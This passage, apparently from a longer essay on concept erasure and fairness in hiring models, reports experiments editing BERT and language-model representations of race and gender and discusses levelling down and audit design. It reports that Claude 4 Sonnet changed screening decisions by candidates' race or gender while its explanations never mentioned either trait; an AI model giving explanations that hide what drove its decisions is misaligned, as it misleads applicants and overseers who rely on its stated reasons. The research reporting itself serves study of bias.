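Matching averages made toxicity easier to predict but reduced the gap by more than a third. Also matching covariances hid toxicity best but left a gap twice as large as the autoencoder's. A fixed classifier responds only to certain patterns, so an edit can correct those and leave others that a new probe can detect. The same reasoning applies to a hiring model that isn't retrained, although toxicity is not a protected trait and these edits convert one group into the other instead of erasing the difference.

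The researchers also changed the BERT representations of women's biographies to resemble those of men's. A fixed gender classifier classified 99.9% of the converted representations as men's, but the root-mean-square gap in profession recognition was still 0.105. They write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### Language models that screen applicants

Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview the candidates. They varied the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over the four.

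With short, simple prompts, race made a difference of less than 2 points in the open models. Adding a description of the employer from Meta's careers page raised the gap to as much as 11 points in Mistral Small, one of the open models. Three commercial models of the time showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any bias that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

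Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either trait.

The researchers then edited four open models, since the method needs access to a model's internal features. At each layer they did the following:

1. They averaged the internal features over a separate set of artificial texts about Black people and about white people, and did the same for men and women.
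2. They took the difference between the two averages, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector u.
3. During screening, they moved the features v of every word to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests. The table shows its side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The interview rates are averages over all candidates when the prompt included realistic details.

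| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

A cruder edit, which set the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

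The edit also worked when the résumé signalled race only indirectly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. The edit reduced this gap, typically to below 2.5 points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. But they had found the race direction in unrelated texts, so they argue that the edit's success suggests the models were responding to race.

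This is good evidence that a linear edit can change decisions without removing every trace of a trait. The researchers did not attempt complete removal. The result may not hold for every model or method. Karvonen and Marks report that in a 2025 study, Nguyen and Tan cut racial bias by only about half in two smaller models, and that their edit transferred poorly between prompts.

The study also can't show whether the edit removed legitimate information, because nobody recorded which candidates were qualified. A model unaffected by names could still select real men and women at very different rates if their résumés differ.

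### How a disparity survives erasure

An employer's model often has other inputs besides the erased representation, and refitting it can make it rely on them more. Suppose past assessors scored men 3 points higher than equally skilled women. If the résumé embedding encodes sex, a model trained on those scores reproduces the 3-point gap. The employer then erases sex from the embedding, leaving only skill, which is unrelated to sex or to years spent caring for relatives. But the employer keeps a separate field for those years, which average one for men and four for women, with a standard deviation of two in each group.

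In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, years of care explain 36% of the variance in sex. A refitted linear regression therefore deducts 0.36 points for each year of care, although care has no effect on skill. Men average three fewer years of care, so they regain 1.08 of the 3 points. In this setting, the share of the prejudice that returns equals the share of variance in sex that the remaining field explains.

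A change in the population can also bring a gap back. In the earlier two-dimensional example, LEACE left one usable number, t = 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, with equal averages for men and women. If next year's men still average 0.64 higher than women on the first number but have the same average on the second, their average t will be 0.38 higher. If t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, an employer who selects everyone above the overall average would select about 58% of the men and 42% of the women.

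A biased task label can hide a disparity or make a fair model look unfair. In the earlier example of prejudiced records, a model that selects exactly the 225 men and 225 women who are truly qualified would select 75% of the men recorded as qualified and 100% of such women. An audit based on those records would show a 25-point gap against men. A model that copies the records would pass the same audit while rejecting a third of the truly qualified women and none of the truly qualified men.

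### Who bears the cost

Equal interview rates after an edit do not show whether one group's rate rose or the other's fell. If Mistral's average interview rates cover the same decisions as its 11-point gap, it selected about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates for interviews before the edit. Afterwards it selected about 33% of each group, so the edit lowered the rate for Black candidates by roughly 12 points without raising the rate for white candidates.

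Philosophers call this levelling down. Critics of equality as a goal ask what is good about a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Someone could reply that the Black candidates had no claim to the extra interviews, because those came from a preference based on race. Even so, the white candidates whom the model had treated less favourably got no more interviews than before.

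Erasure does not always level down. The same edit raised Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate by 13.5 points, more than enough for both groups to gain. An employer that ranks candidates by score can also keep the number of interviews constant by moving the cut-off after erasure. If the cut-off had been moved to keep Mistral's average at its original level of about 40%, white candidates would have gained 5 or 6 points and Black candidates would have lost as many. Closing a gap always transfers places from one group to the other when the number of places is fixed, as it is in most hiring.

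A new cut-off can't restore lost accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment, LEACE made a linear model worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with and without a chest tube. In the professions test, SAL with the old classifier reduced the gap by 0.9 points and accuracy by 3 points, so the smaller gap may partly reflect worse predictions for everybody. If an audit reports only the gap, a reduction caused by worse predictions will look like progress, so the audit should also report the rates for each group.

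### An experiment for a particular system

None of these results can tell an employer what erasure would do to its own decisions. An experiment could, if the employer took these steps:

1. Run every applicant's complete file through the whole hiring process in three versions: without erasure, with erasure and the old model, and with erasure and a refitted model. A fourth version that deletes a random direction would show how much any deletion changes the results.
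2. Use applicants who applied after the engineer fitted the eraser, and who have reported their own sex or race.
3. Establish who is qualified without relying on past assessors, for example by giving a random sample of all applicants a work test that graders mark without knowing who took it. Later job performance is a poorer measure because it exists only for the people hired.
4. Record each group's selection rate, overall and separately for qualified and unqualified people, at the cut-off the employer really uses.
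5. Swap names, pronouns and other cues in the same files, and count how many decisions change.

The experiment needs many applicants. If a model recognises about 70% of the 300 qualified men and 150 qualified women in the pool of 1,000, the gap between the two rates has a standard error of 4.6 points. A fall from 14 points to 12, like the one LEACE produced for professions, would be too small to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 21,000 applicants. Testing both versions on the same applicants would take fewer, because people who get the same decision from both add nothing to the difference.

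The last two steps together help locate any remaining problem. If swapping the cues no longer changes decisions but qualified women still do worse than qualified men, the cause is probably other differences between their files or the labels used to train the model, and erasing more of the same signal is unlikely to help. If swapping the cues still changes decisions, the model is still using the trait, even if a probe can no longer detect it.
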